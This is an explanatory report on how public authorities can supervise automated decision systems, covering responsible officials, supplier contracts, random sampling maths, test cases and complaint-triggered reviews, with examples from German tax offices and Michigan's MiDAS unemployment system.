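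The Finnish act requires a named person to be responsible for quality, whereas Spain also requires the authority to settle who is competent for programming and maintenance. At an agency that buys its software, somebody inside therefore has to answer for work that outsiders do. A party also knows which body to take to court.

When a whole department is formally responsible for supervision, its staff might never open a decision log because everyone assumes that a colleague does. A named official is harder to overlook and easier to question, but the name is no use once that person has moved to another job and nobody has updated the document. An authority could sensibly combine the two models by assigning each task to a department and naming a person and a deputy within it.

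According to Ferrari Zumbini, Spain also requires authorities, under Royal Decree 203/2021, to publish their automated acts with a description of the mechanisms, the data and the underlying logic. Outsiders who know the logic can ask the competent body much more precise questions.

### What the role needs besides a name

The Dutch tax administration lacks basic information about some of its own software. It uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and taxpayers for closer attention, the oldest from around 1994. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) to the administration, summarises what the administration told the authority about them. The year of introduction was unknown for more than 15% of the tools. For over a quarter, the number of selection rules was unknown or the answer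 was missing, and nobody can check whether a tool's rules are lawful without knowing how many it contains.

The tax administration also reported that people were involved in the process for over three quarters of the tools. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied that it still had to examine whether this involvement was meaningful. It had just published its final guidance on that subject, announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Applying the guidance to the tax administration, it explained that an employee needs all the data relevant to the decision, the competence to make it, and the ability and willingness to go against the algorithm. If the employee is under time pressure or the system is confusing, the decision can still be "solely automated" in law, even though somebody looked at it.

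These criteria are for officials who handle individual cases. Someone who supervises a whole system needs much the same things, but in a different form.

The most obvious requirement is knowledge. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects an assessor to understand at least in general how the algorithm reaches its results, because otherwise she would have to redo the entire assessment to judge one outcome. It suggests testing this by asking how the output changes if certain inputs change. A responsible official at the fictional agency should be able to say what happens to an application if the parents separate or the address field is empty, or else know whom to ask. The EDPS proposes that authorities keep an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires.

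The responsible official also needs time. EDPS proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight. This suits someone who watches a stream of cases, but someone who supervises a system needs reserved hours, and extra staff when something goes wrong. If the official has four hours a week for supervision, reviewing the 50 shared-custody cases, which takes 25 to 150 hours, would occupy her for six to 38 weeks, during which she could check nothing else.

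A supervisor's access to the decision logs affects which questions she asks. If she can search the logs herself, she can check out of curiosity how many applications had an empty address field. If she has to order a report from the IT department or pay the supplier for one, she will probably ask only when she already suspects a fault. She needs permission to read and search the logs but not to alter them, and the agency can hide personal details she does not need.

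Authority means that the supervisor can act on what she finds. In one example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' draft, a manager gets an automatic message that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. To prevent this, the EDPS wants the task description to explicitly include the power to override. It also proposes a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which would let operators pause or halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic problem.

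The responsible official should be able to act on a suspected fault, because wrong decisions will continue to go out if she has to prove it first. But stopping the system also delays all the correct decisions. A reasonable compromise would let her divert one type of case on suspicion, such as the six applications a week with an empty address field, and leave a longer halt of the whole system to the head. She should be able to reach the head, or a deputy, on the same day.

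Finally, the supervisor must be able to do all this without harming her own career. Polish employment advisers could formally override their profiling tool, but they had reason to hesitate. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Recording overrides is sensible in itself, and EDPS recommends it. But the Polish staff saw the record as a threat, because only those who disagreed with the software would have to explain themselves. An authority could reduce this effect by occasionally also asking staff why they accepted a result.

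The EDPS describes its checklist as an aid to reflection, not a test of compliance. A responsible official can use it to argue for more time or a clearer mandate, but it does not entitle her to either.

### Does personal liability help?

A named official who may face punishment has a strong reason to look for faults and to insist on the time and access she needs. She can tell her superior that she will not answer for a system whose logs she cannot read. Liability also gives the party to a case someone to hold to account, which is a large part of why Finland chose this model.

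The alternative is to hold the organisation accountable. Hirvonen raised the choice between a personally accountable official and an accountable legal entity when the Finnish bill was before Parliament. Drawing on research into accidents in fields such as aviation, railways and medicine, Hirvonen has also argued that sanctions may discourage people from learning from mistakes. People who fear punishment talk less openly about their errors and near misses, so the organisation learns of fewer of them. In railway workplaces with a culture of blame, for instance, frontline staff were reluctant to report incidents to their superiors. Accidents in complex systems also tend to have several causes, so punishing one person can leave other causes in place.

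The fault with the secret addresses fits this description. The lawyer approved a lawful rule, the programmer implemented it as he understood it, and the register sent what it was supposed to send. A prosecutor would struggle to find a culprit, and a search for one would give both the lawyer and the programmer a reason to say as little as possible.

The Finnish act makes this tension worse in one respect. The people best placed to write the error record that section 28 c requires may have made the mistakes it describes, and they may be criminally liable for them under section 28 g. They might then be tempted to describe a serious fault as minor.

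Much therefore depends on how serious a mistake must be before it is punished. EU Regulation 376/2014, on the reporting of occurrences in civil aviation, protects staff who report safety problems unless they engaged in wilful misconduct or manifestly and seriously disregarded an obvious risk. Hirvonen sees no real contradiction between criminal liability and learning if only the more serious acts are punishable. Clear duties can even protect officials by showing what others could reasonably expect of them.

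With such a threshold, an official who ignores three reports about the same fault would be liable, but one who made reasonable checks and missed the empty address field would not. This distinction seems right. The first official already knows of the problem, and a sanction can provide a reason to act. The second has to discover a fault nobody has noticed yet, so she depends on colleagues who are willing to say that they may have made a mistake.

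The research behind this argument comes mostly from workplaces where accidents are hard to miss. A wrong refusal of child benefit can go unnoticed for years, so an authority probably depends even more on people volunteering what they know, and may also depend more on someone having a duty to look for errors. That is a reason to hold people liable for neglecting this duty while protecting anyone who promptly reports an error, including their own.

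Whatever the liability rules, the authority must not use the supervisor as a substitute for a sound system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns against making the assessor solely responsible for outcomes, since the organisation chose to use the algorithm. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an analysis of their underlying causes instead of a search for scapegoats. It adds that a system that often needs human intervention to work correctly should not be in use until its design is fixed.

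### When a supplier runs the software

An authority that buys its software remains responsible for the decisions, as the Estonian court ruled in the case about school places. But the supplier may hold the code and the logs and employ the only people who understand them. The authority can then fulfil its duties only if the contract obliges the supplier to help.

The Finnish duties suggest what such a contract should contain:

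| What the authority must do | What the contract should secure |
|---|---|
| Monitor whether decisions are correct | Staff can read and search the decision log without ordering a report |
| Show for five years which rules decided a case | The authority gets the logs and all versions of the rules in a readable format, even after the contract ends |
| Check the procedure whenever it changes | No update goes live before the authority has tested and approved it |
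| Correct errors without delay | The supplier has fixed deadlines for faults that could affect decisions |
| Document an error and its effects | The supplier helps to find all the decisions that the fault affected |

The deadline for corrections needs careful wording. Suppose the invented agency had bought its software and reported the problem with the empty address field. The supplier could reply that the program meets the specification and treat the repair as a new order, with a new price and a place at the end of the queue. The agency therefore needs a deadline clause that covers any fault that could make a decision wrong, whether it lies in the code, the rules or the data. After the repair, the parties can settle who pays for it.

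The agency should also be able to divert a type of case or stop the system without the supplier's help. Otherwise, the responsible official can stop the system only during the supplier's office hours. If the supplier serves other authorities, the contract should require it to tell the agency about any fault in the shared software that it discovers there.

Suppliers may object that the code is a trade secret. In most of the legal systems that Ferrari Zumbini compares, transparency takes priority over trade secrecy when the rights of the people concerned are at stake. French courts do not let authorities invoke trade secrets to withhold information about an algorithm that affects decisions on individual rights. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court recognised the right of Civio, a non-profit organisation, to see the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who is eligible for a social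 subsidy.

These rules and rulings help outsiders who want to understand a decision, but they do not entitle the authority to change a supplier's program or provide it with anyone who can read the program. An authority that has outsourced all its technical knowledge can deal with the legal questions about the empty address field but not the technical ones. It needs at least one employee, or an adviser independent of the supplier, who can find out what the program does when the field is empty.

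## How do periodic checks find errors?

A periodic check is an examination of the system on a fixed schedule. Even an official with time, authority and a searchable log cannot check every decision, so the check has to be selective. Officials can decide a random sample of cases again by hand, run test cases with known answers through the software, compare refusal rates and other totals, or trace the data behind a decision to its source. An authority needs several of these checks because each misses faults that another would catch.

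### Deciding a random sample again by hand

Someone who does not run the system draws a random sample from the log of all automated decisions in the period. A sample drawn only from appeals would leave out everyone who never complained. This person then removes the result and the reasons from each file and gives an experienced official only the application and the evidence. The official decides the case afresh from the statute, because following the processing rules would repeat any mistake in them.

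Nobody compares the two results until then. If they differ, a third person, preferably a lawyer, works out whether the software was wrong, the official was wrong or the law permits both results. Without this step, the comparison is almost useless for finding rare faults. If the official gets 2% of cases wrong, he makes about 40 mistakes in a sample of 2,000, while the custody fault affects half a case on average.

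The official who decides a case as a check must not see the system's result, to prevent automation bias. The NSW Ombudsman's guide for agencies in New South Wales, Australia, *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, recommends regularly holding back a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system. The software can process copies of these cases for comparison. Applicants in the sample get a human decision from the start, but they may wait longer for it.

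This check can reveal a misread statute, a coding error or a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But if the official relies on the same wrong data as the software, both will reach the same wrong result. The check also often misses rare faults, especially when the sample is small.

### How large must the sample be?

Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong. A randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n such decisions are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

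1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an official needs to check enough random cases that (1 − p)^n is 5% or less, where p is the error rate and n is the number of cases. The smallest such n is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the official needs 299 cases, and if 0.1% are wrong, 2,995. Dividing three by the error rate gives a quick estimate.

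These numbers assume that reviewers recognise every error they see, which is optimistic. If they notice only 60% of errors, then at a true error rate of 1% they will find errors in only about 0.6% of cases, and they need to check 498 cases instead of 299.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed if reviewers notice every error | Cases needed if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
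| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 0.025% (the custody fault) | 11,982 | 19,971 |

The custody fault affects 50 of the invented agency's 200,000 yearly decisions. At half an hour per case, a random sample of 2,000 would take one official about 1,000 hours, more than half a working year, and would have only about a 39% chance of including any of the 50. If reviewers notice 60% of errors, the chance that they find one falls to 26%. For a 95% chance, the agency would have to examine nearly 12,000 decisions. (The true number is slightly lower, because the formula ignores the fact that nobody draws the same case twice.)

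A sample without errors is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the official finds nothing wrong in 2,000 cases, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.15%. For an agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year, that could still mean up to about 300 wrong ones. A report of "no errors found" to the head of the authority should include this number.

The EDPS checklist proposes sampling decision logs at a defined rate and gives 10% as an example, which no authority should treat as a norm. At the invented agency, a 10% sample would mean 20,000 cases and 10,000 hours of work, with a 99% chance of including at least one custody error. An authority that makes 500 decisions a year would examine only 50, and if five of the 500 were wrong, it would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them. Unless the sample covers a large part of all decisions, the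 chance of finding an error depends much more on the number of cases sampled than on the percentage.

### Sampling by type of case

The custody errors are rare overall but more common among applications from parents who share custody. Suppose 4,000 such applications arrive each year, and the fault occurs only when the parents change their arrangement mid-month, which happens in 50 cases. The software then gets 1.25% of shared-custody cases wrong. A random sample of 239 shared-custody cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error, whereas a random sample of 2,000 from all applications would contain only about 40 shared-custody cases.

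The agency can benefit from this even if it doesn't suspect a problem with custody cases. It can divide its applications into ten types, including shared custody, and draw 200 from each. It still checks 2,000 cases, but the chance of including a custody error rises from 39% to about 92%.

Useful types are based on differences in how people are treated in the law or the data, such as income from abroad, a recent move or a child close to the age limit. A missing value can also define a type. An official who randomly selects 14 of the 300 applications with an empty address field has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 60 families whose address is secret. In a random sample of 2,000 from all applications, the chance would be 45%. The list of possible field values that lawyers and programmers draw up together is therefore also a good sampling plan, as long as the log records those values.

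An agency that samples in this way has to estimate errors separately for each type of case. Suppose the reviewers find three errors in the 200 shared-custody cases and none in the other 1,800. The error rate for shared-custody cases is then 1.5%, which gives an estimate of 60 wrong decisions among the 4,000 such cases each year. Dividing three by all 2,000 sampled cases would give a rate of 0.15%, or 300 wrong decisions a year. That figure is too high because shared-custody cases make up a far larger share of the sample than of all applications.

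The sample should include both grants and refusals. The EDPS also wants samples to cover both positive and negative outcomes. If the software grants 95% of applications, a random sample of 2,000 contains only about 100 refusals, so the agency should draw extra ones. It should still check grants, because overpaid families rarely complain and may face a demand for repayment years later. The NSW Ombudsman recommends reviewing both false positives and false negatives among the errors that users collect. In a fraud check, these are honest people the system flags and fraudsters it misses.

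### Test cases with known answers

Software that applies written rules always gives the same answer to the same facts. One suitable test case is therefore enough to expose a fault, even if the situation rarely occurs.

Lawyers build a set of test cases by going through the statute condition by condition and inventing applicants, such as a child one day below the age limit, a child one day above it, and parents who separate in mid-month. They write down the correct answer to each case before anyone runs it. Testers run the whole set through the software whenever something changes and compare the results with these answers. If a result differs, the new version stays out of use until the lawyers establish whether the software or the expected answer is wrong. Programmers call this regression testing because it is mainly meant to show whether a change has broken something that used to work.

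The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, recommends tests each time an agency modifies its system, starting from the first level of legislative rules. It also includes the question of whether the policy owner, the unit responsible for the content of the rules, leads the tests whose correct outcomes are known in advance. This is sensible because programmers who wrote the expected answers would probably take them from the specification. For the same reason, the NSW Ombudsman prefers that lawyers who did not help design a system carry out its legal audit.

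German tax law has a similar rule for software that the tax authorities have not issued. Under section 87c of the Fiscal Code (English translation published by the legal database juris), manufacturers must test such programs before release and after every modification. They must keep the record of the latest test for five years.

Even a test with an ordinary shared-custody family would miss the custody fault, which occurs only when the arrangement changes mid-month. Lawyers cannot cover every combination of facts either, because ten yes-or-no facts about a family produce 1,024 cases and 20 produce more than a million. The software could run them all overnight, but nobody could write out the correct answers needed to check the results. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests asking outside organisations for scenarios that test the limits of a system. An advice centre for separated parents might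 well have thought of the mid-month change.

The set of test cases should also grow over time. When officials find a fault in some other way, they can add a case that reproduces it, so that the checks detect the fault if a later update brings it back. If the agency still decides claims for earlier periods, it also needs test cases for the older versions of the rules.

Learned models are harder to test in this way, because no statute determines the right score for a jobseeker. An authority can rerun past cases whose outcomes people have carefully established. But retraining a model can change many individual results, so testers usually have to judge the share of correct results instead of requiring every result to be correct.

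### Comparing outcome rates

Each week, the agency counts how many applications of each type the software grants, refuses or passes to an official, and calculates the average payment. It also works out the range within which each number would normally vary by chance. Staff open the cases behind a number only when it falls well outside that range.

Suppose the software refuses 5% of applications, which is about 10,000 refusals a year. That total varies by around 100 (one standard deviation) through chance, so 50 wrongful refusals would not stand out. Among the 4,000 shared-custody applications, the agency would expect about 200 refusals, give or take 14. If there are 250, the difference is more than three times the usual variation and is worth investigating. After only three months, the agency would see about 62 refusals where it expected 50, give or take seven, and that difference could easily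 be due to chance.

Comparing rates over time works best for faults that begin on a particular day, for instance when a register changes its format. A fault that has existed since launch causes no jump, because the rate has always been slightly too high. Officials can find such a fault only by comparing groups, such as parents with shared custody and other parents.

A difference between groups does not prove an error, because their circumstances may differ in legally relevant ways. An authority may also lack the data for the comparison, or may not be allowed to use them. The more groups it compares, the more false alarms it gets. If it investigates every difference of more than two standard deviations, about five in every 100 groups will exceed that threshold by chance.

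Some faults leave the rates unchanged. If the software wrongly refuses 50 families and wrongly pays 50 others, the refusal rate stays the same. Officials should therefore use rates to decide which files to open, but should never treat them as proof that the decisions are correct.

### Checking data against their source

To check the data, an official lists the facts that the software used in a decision and obtains each one again from a different source, such as the applicant's form, a payslip or the population register. She then looks for values that are wrong, missing, out of date or in the wrong field. An official who is already redoing a sample of decisions by hand can check the data in the same files after recording her own decision.

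Software can do some of the checking. Every night, it can compare the number of records a register sent with the number that arrived, look for impossible dates and count empty fields. These checks cover every case and cost little to run once built.

Accurate data can also mislead if two systems define a term differently. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives "spouse" and "income" as examples of terms on which connected systems should agree. If the tax office reports yearly income before tax and the benefits rules mean monthly income after tax, decisions can be wrong even when every figure matches its source. The Ombudsman also says that agencies using third-party data should consider giving people an opportunity to dispute it.

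A data check does not reveal a wrong rule applied to correct data, or an error in the source itself.

| Check | Faults it reveals best | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a random sample again by hand | Misread law, coding errors and overlooked situations that affect many cases | Rare faults, and wrong data on which the official also relies |
| Test cases with known answers | Errors that a change introduces, and rare situations that somebody has thought of | Situations that nobody has thought of, and faults in real data |
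| Comparing outcome rates | Sudden changes and unequal results between groups | Small faults and errors that cancel each other out |
| Checking data against their source | Wrong, missing, outdated or misplaced data | Wrong rules, and errors in the source itself |

### Random selection in German tax law

Germany has written random selection into its tax law. Since January 2017, its tax offices have been able to issue assessments without any official reading the return. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform, explains that a risk management system, whose technical details are secret, selects the returns that an official must check. The system looks for signs that the state might lose tax, such as figures that differ sharply from the previous year's.

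Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets four minimum requirements for the system:

- It must select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine comprehensively.
- Officials must examine the matters that the filter flags.
- Officials must be able to pick other cases for a comprehensive examination themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose.

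Random selection tests the filter because it includes cases the filter lets through, which nobody would otherwise read. It can also reveal taxpayers who pay too much, whom a filter built to find lost revenue is unlikely to flag. Officials can follow a hunch by picking cases themselves, but these cases are a poor measure of the overall error rate because officials choose files that look odd. The section does not specify how many cases are "sufficient".

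German tax offices have had more trouble with the quality of the examinations than with their number. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate, looked into this in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020). The state had set its random quota at 3% of income tax cases and lowered it to 2%, the level in the other states, from tax year 2018. With more than 1.3 million assessments a year, 2% is about 26,000 cases. A fault as rare as the one with the custody cases would appear in six or seven of them on average.

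A periodic check finds an error only if somebody recognises it. The auditors reviewed 488 randomly selected assessments and found that officials had handled 293 of them (60%) deficiently. This figure describes the officials' work, not the software's error rate. The officials examined the random cases no more thoroughly than those in which they only had to settle individual warnings from the filter. In four out of five cases they made no enquiries about the facts, and often they did not even check a doubtful distance between home and workplace.

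The resulting assessments were more than €184,000 too low in total and almost €9,000 too high.

The same auditors found that in almost 40% of the cases they examined, the tax offices' systems had not correctly recorded what the taxpayers had declared. Figures were often entered under the wrong code, and sometimes the same item had different codes in successive years, which made comparisons over time impossible. Federal and state working groups use results from the random cases to adjust the filter nationwide, so poor examinations in one state can affect the rules everywhere.

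The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz asked for precise instructions requiring officials to examine the whole return, ignore thresholds for small amounts, request documents and record their legal reasoning. The auditors said officials should not accept a claim just because it seems credible and plausible, and they wanted section heads to countersign the randomly selected cases. The state tax office replied that most of the cases dated from before it had trained its staff, and that officials were now changing more returns.

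In a similar dispute, Bavaria's finance ministry rejected special quality teams for the random cases because there was no evidence from several states that they helped. The auditors at the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof replied that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so nobody could have expected evidence from several states. In their status report, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the auditors accepted that the ministry had largely met their concerns, mainly through training and a conference. The report gives no sample size or error rate that would show whether the examinations have improved.

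### How often to check

A yearly check is too late for a fault that produces a wrong decision every week. The agency can spread its sample over the four quarters without adding work. If it examines 50 shared-custody cases each quarter instead of 200 in December, the first quarter's sample has a 47% chance of containing an error, and the chance rises to 72% by the middle of the year. A fault found in March has affected about 12 families, instead of 50 by December.

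Changes need a separate check. If an update introduces a fault on 1 November, five out of six cases in a sample from the whole year would predate it. The agency should therefore run its test cases before the update goes live and draw a separate sample from the first weeks afterwards. The same applies when the law, an application form or a connected register changes.

Checks that take less work can run more often. Software can count records and empty fields every night, and a responsible official can look at the outcome rates each week. The interval between checks has to be shorter than the period the authority keeps its logs.

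The Ombudsman guides do not prescribe an interval between checks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to decide early how often they will monitor the system, which data they will use and who will act on the results. Its guide mentions complaints as one source of data, and a complaint can also prompt an unscheduled check. The NSW Ombudsman adds that a schedule should be sustainable and that an agency cannot simply copy another's.

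Periodic checks are hard to sustain when software produces work faster than people can do it. In December 2022, three digital checklists at the tax offices of Baden-Württemberg contained around 800,000 entries still awaiting review by staff, according to the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Umgang der Steuerverwaltung mit digitalen Prüflisten* (2024). Section heads were supposed to take regular samples to see whether staff were working through the lists. An agency that can examine only 500 cases a quarter should plan for that number and examine them properly.

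### MiDAS in Michigan

In late 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle unemployment insurance. The software also looked for fraud and imposed penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, often without an official's involvement. The state stopped these fully automated fraud decisions in August 2015.

Two years later the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties from this period that nobody had appealed, and it published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. In the other 22,589 cases, an investigator had looked at the case after the computer flagged it, and the agency reversed 44%. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000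 findings, or 70%, and had to refund $20.8 million.

A first review in 2016 gave another figure, 93%. The state had by then examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The later figure of 85% is better to use because it covers more cases.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received more money than they were entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. The fraud findings and penalties in those cases were still wrong.

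With an error rate of 85%, a small sample would have been enough for the state to find the problem. An official who decided ten randomly chosen cases again in the first week would probably have found that the computer had got eight or nine of them wrong. The chance that all ten were correct was less than one in 100 million.

This assumes that the official would have applied the law correctly, and there is reason to doubt that. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, traces 72% of the reversals to the agency's practice of spreading the wages employers reported for a quarter evenly over all its weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Her wages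 would average $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

The US Department of Labor did not disallow this averaging until later. In 2013, an official who accepted the practice would have confirmed the accusation even without seeing the computer's result. This may be one reason so many of the findings that investigators had reviewed were also wrong.

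Checking the data against their source would have exposed the averaging directly. For a few dozen accused people, the agency could have asked employers in which weeks they had paid wages. It later found that employers were often reluctant to provide this information, but answers from some of them would have been enough to show the pattern. Such a check might also have revealed a second fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a republished newspaper investigation, describes a major problem with importing data into MiDAS, which meant that the system often accused people without all the necessary information.

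The growth of the agency's fund for penalties and interest was also a warning sign. MIRS News Service, citing an analysis by the House Fiscal Agency, reported that the fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. A 33-fold increase was reason enough to check some case files, although managers could have taken some increase as a sign that the state's new system for finding fraud was working. Appeal results also suggested a problem. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state's Auditor General found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them.

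The cause of a changed rate can be hard to find. In Michigan, the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, according to Bridge Michigan. But the state had restricted eligibility by law two years before it introduced MiDAS, so the fall alone does not show how much the software contributed.

The best early check would therefore have been for officials to decide a small random sample of cases in the first weeks, using the statute and weekly wage records. It would have taken a few days and could have spared tens of thousands of people a false accusation.

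Test cases would have been more useful for a later fault. In 2020 the US Congress created special pandemic unemployment benefits through the CARES Act. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said in its response to an audit that MiDAS could decide on fraud in these claims only for certain issues, such as pay or availability for work. Nobody had programmed it to do so for others, including some questions about eligibility for the new benefits. Testing one invented claim for each issue would have revealed the gap before launch.

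By then there were also errors in the opposite direction. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that state auditors had examined 25 cases of misrepresentation and found penalties missing or wrong in 84% of them, which they attributed to faulty programming. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%, but the system would need repair even at the lower rate.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency objected to another part of the audit, in which the auditors had looked at only five investigations by its staff. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic era issues* (2023), it argued that five cases were "not a true sample" of that work. The objection is fair if the aim is to estimate an error rate, because even if all five had been faultless, the true rate could still have been as high as 45%. But a single wrong decision is enough to show that a fault exists,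 and the agency then has to find out how many other people the fault affects.

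## When should an error reported by an affected person trigger a review of the system?

A single reported error should trigger a review of the whole system if the official handling the report finds that the system caused the error. Such reports can reveal errors that scheduled checks easily miss. At the hypothetical benefits agency, a random sample of 2,000 decisions has only a 39% chance of including any of the 50 custody errors, but a parent who complains about one brings it to the agency's attention directly. The agency will then learn of the fault in the system only if someone asks why the decision was wrong.

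### Following one report

Suppose a boy who has lived with his father starts spending half his time with his mother on 14 March, and she applies for her share of the benefit. The software rejects her application because it checks only where the child lived on the first day of the month, although the statute counts from the day of the change. The mother doesn't know the cause, but she is sure the refusal is wrong, and she phones the agency.

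She could also have appealed, asked the agency to correct her data, complained to an ombudsman or gone to court. A phone call is easiest for her but leaves the least detailed record. An appeal obliges the agency to answer, and a court can settle what the law means, though often years later. If one parent phones, another appeals and another writes to the ombudsman, then the call centre, the appeals unit and the legal department each know of only one odd case. The agency therefore needs a single list of all reports, however they arrive, with the ground of each complaint. The ground should be specific enough to show a pattern, such as "custody changed in mid-month" rather than "refusal".

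The official who handles the mother's report first decides her case again from the statute and pays her the money. This resolves her complaint, but if the official closes the file here, the software will refuse another family about a week later. Over a year, five parents might complain and get their money while 45 other families go without, and the agency's statistics would still show every complaint as resolved.

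The official therefore has to keep the file open and find out whether the error came from this case or from the system. With a usable decision log, he can compare each piece of data with the application and each step with the statute. If the mother had typed the wrong date, the error would be specific to her case, unless other parents also misread that question. A wrong entry in a register may also affect only her, but he has to find out how it got there. If all the data were right and the result was still wrong, the system is at fault, and everyone in her situation gets the same wrong result.

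Here the application gives the correct date, but the log shows that the software used the child's home on 1 March. To confirm his suspicion, the official enters two invented applications in a test copy of the system, identical except that the custody arrangement changes on the 14th in the first and on the 1st in the second. The software refuses the first and grants the second. The test takes perhaps an hour and shows that the fault affects parents whose arrangement changes in mid-month.

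One wrong result from a learned model is only weak evidence of a malfunction, so the official has to check whether the model errs more often in a group of similar cases than the authority was prepared to accept.

Once the official has confirmed the fault, he informs the people who can stop or divert the affected cases. Someone must also carry out a look-back review to find the affected families who never phoned. The review starts from the date the faulty rule came into use. If that was three years ago, the agency has since decided about 12,000 applications involving shared custody. It runs them all through the corrected software and compares the new results with the old. About 150 will differ, and officials examine those by hand, which takes 75 to 450 hours at the Danish rate of 30 minutes to three hours per case.

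The search should cover every case the fault could affect, not only families like the one that reported it. Software that checks custody only on the first of the month may also check residence only on that date, and so overlook a family's move into the country on the 10th. Programmers can search the code for every rule that uses a family's situation on the first of the month, and the agency can then include the cases those rules affect.

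Afterwards, the agency corrects the decisions as far as the law allows and writes to the families without waiting for them to apply. It should also record how it searched, so that an auditor can see which cases the search left out.

### Which reports should start a review?

When an official has confirmed that the system caused an error, the look-back review should start immediately, regardless of the number of complaints. If the official cannot confirm the cause because the log is incomplete or the supplier takes weeks to answer, two or three reports on the same ground should be enough to trigger a system check.

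While an agency waits for more reports, the system can go on making wrong decisions. If one in ten affected families complains, the first complaint comes on average from the tenth affected family, the third from the thirtieth and the fifth from the fiftieth. At one wrong decision a week, the fifth complaint will take about a year to arrive.

An unusual number of complaints is also a reason to open the files, even if nobody has found a common cause. Suppose complaints on one ground average four a week. If they arrive independently of each other and at a steady rate, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k complaints is:

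e^(−4) × 4^k / k!

Adding up the chances for 12, 13, 14 and so on gives about 0.09%. Twelve or more complaints in a week would therefore occur by chance about once in 1,100 weeks, or 21 years. Lower thresholds produce more false alarms:

| Complaints in one week | Chance in an ordinary week | False alarm about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5.1% | 20 weeks |
| 10 or more | 0.8% | 123 weeks |
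| 12 or more | 0.09% | 1,100 weeks |

A false alarm takes an official some hours of reading, whereas a high threshold can let a new fault run for longer. If a faulty update triples complaints to an average of 12 a week, a threshold of 12 complaints a week has a 54% chance of triggering a review in the first week and a 79% chance within two weeks. With a threshold of eight, the chance in the first week is 91%.

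If the agency watches 30 grounds that each average four complaints a week, even the threshold of 12 produces a false alarm about every 37 weeks. Complaints also don't always arrive independently. A newspaper article or a leaflet from an advice centre may prompt many people to complain about an old fault, or about decisions that were correct. Somebody should still read the complaints, but a jump in their number is not enough to establish that the system has changed.

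Counting complaints would not reveal the custody fault. If each of the 50 wrongly treated applicants has a 10% chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint during the year is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%, but the expected number is only five. If the agency already receives four complaints a week about custody for other reasons, those five raise the yearly total from about 208 to 213, and that total typically varies by about 14 through chance alone. The agency will almost certainly receive a phone call that could lead it to the fault, but the call will seem ordinary.

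If the agency receives 2,000 complaints a year and spends an extra 15 minutes looking for the cause of each reported error, it needs 500 hours, about half the time needed for the random sample of 2,000 decisions. Even if officials recognised a system cause only half of the time, they would have a 92% chance of finding the custody fault within the year. For rare faults that hurt people, this is a better use of the hours than a larger random sample.

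### Errors that nobody reports

The calculation assumes that 10% of affected people complain, but the real share may be much lower. In Michigan, nobody had appealed the roughly 44,000 fraud findings that the state later reversed. If only 1% of the wrongly treated applicants at the benefits agency complained, the chance of at least one complaint in a year would fall to about 40%.

Some people stay silent because they do not realise that the decision is wrong. *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, an undated University of Helsinki article about the work of two researchers, cites studies in which people tended to trust computers to be correct and objective. This trust may make them more hesitant to challenge an algorithm's decision, such as one about their taxes. Riikka Koulu, who leads the research project, adds that computer skills are not enough, because people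 also have to understand how the authorities work. A 20-year-old may fill in the online form easily but not know that she can contest the result.

People who complain are a poor sample of those affected, so an authority cannot estimate its error rate from complaints. Nor should it take a month with few complaints as evidence that the software works. Complaints are an even poorer guide to errors in people's favour, which the authority has to find through its own checks.

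The reasons given in a decision also affect whether the person can identify an error. If the letter to the mother says only that she does not meet the conditions for the benefit, she has to guess what went wrong, even though she knows the facts best. If it says that her son did not live with her on 1 March, she can see at once that the agency used the wrong day.

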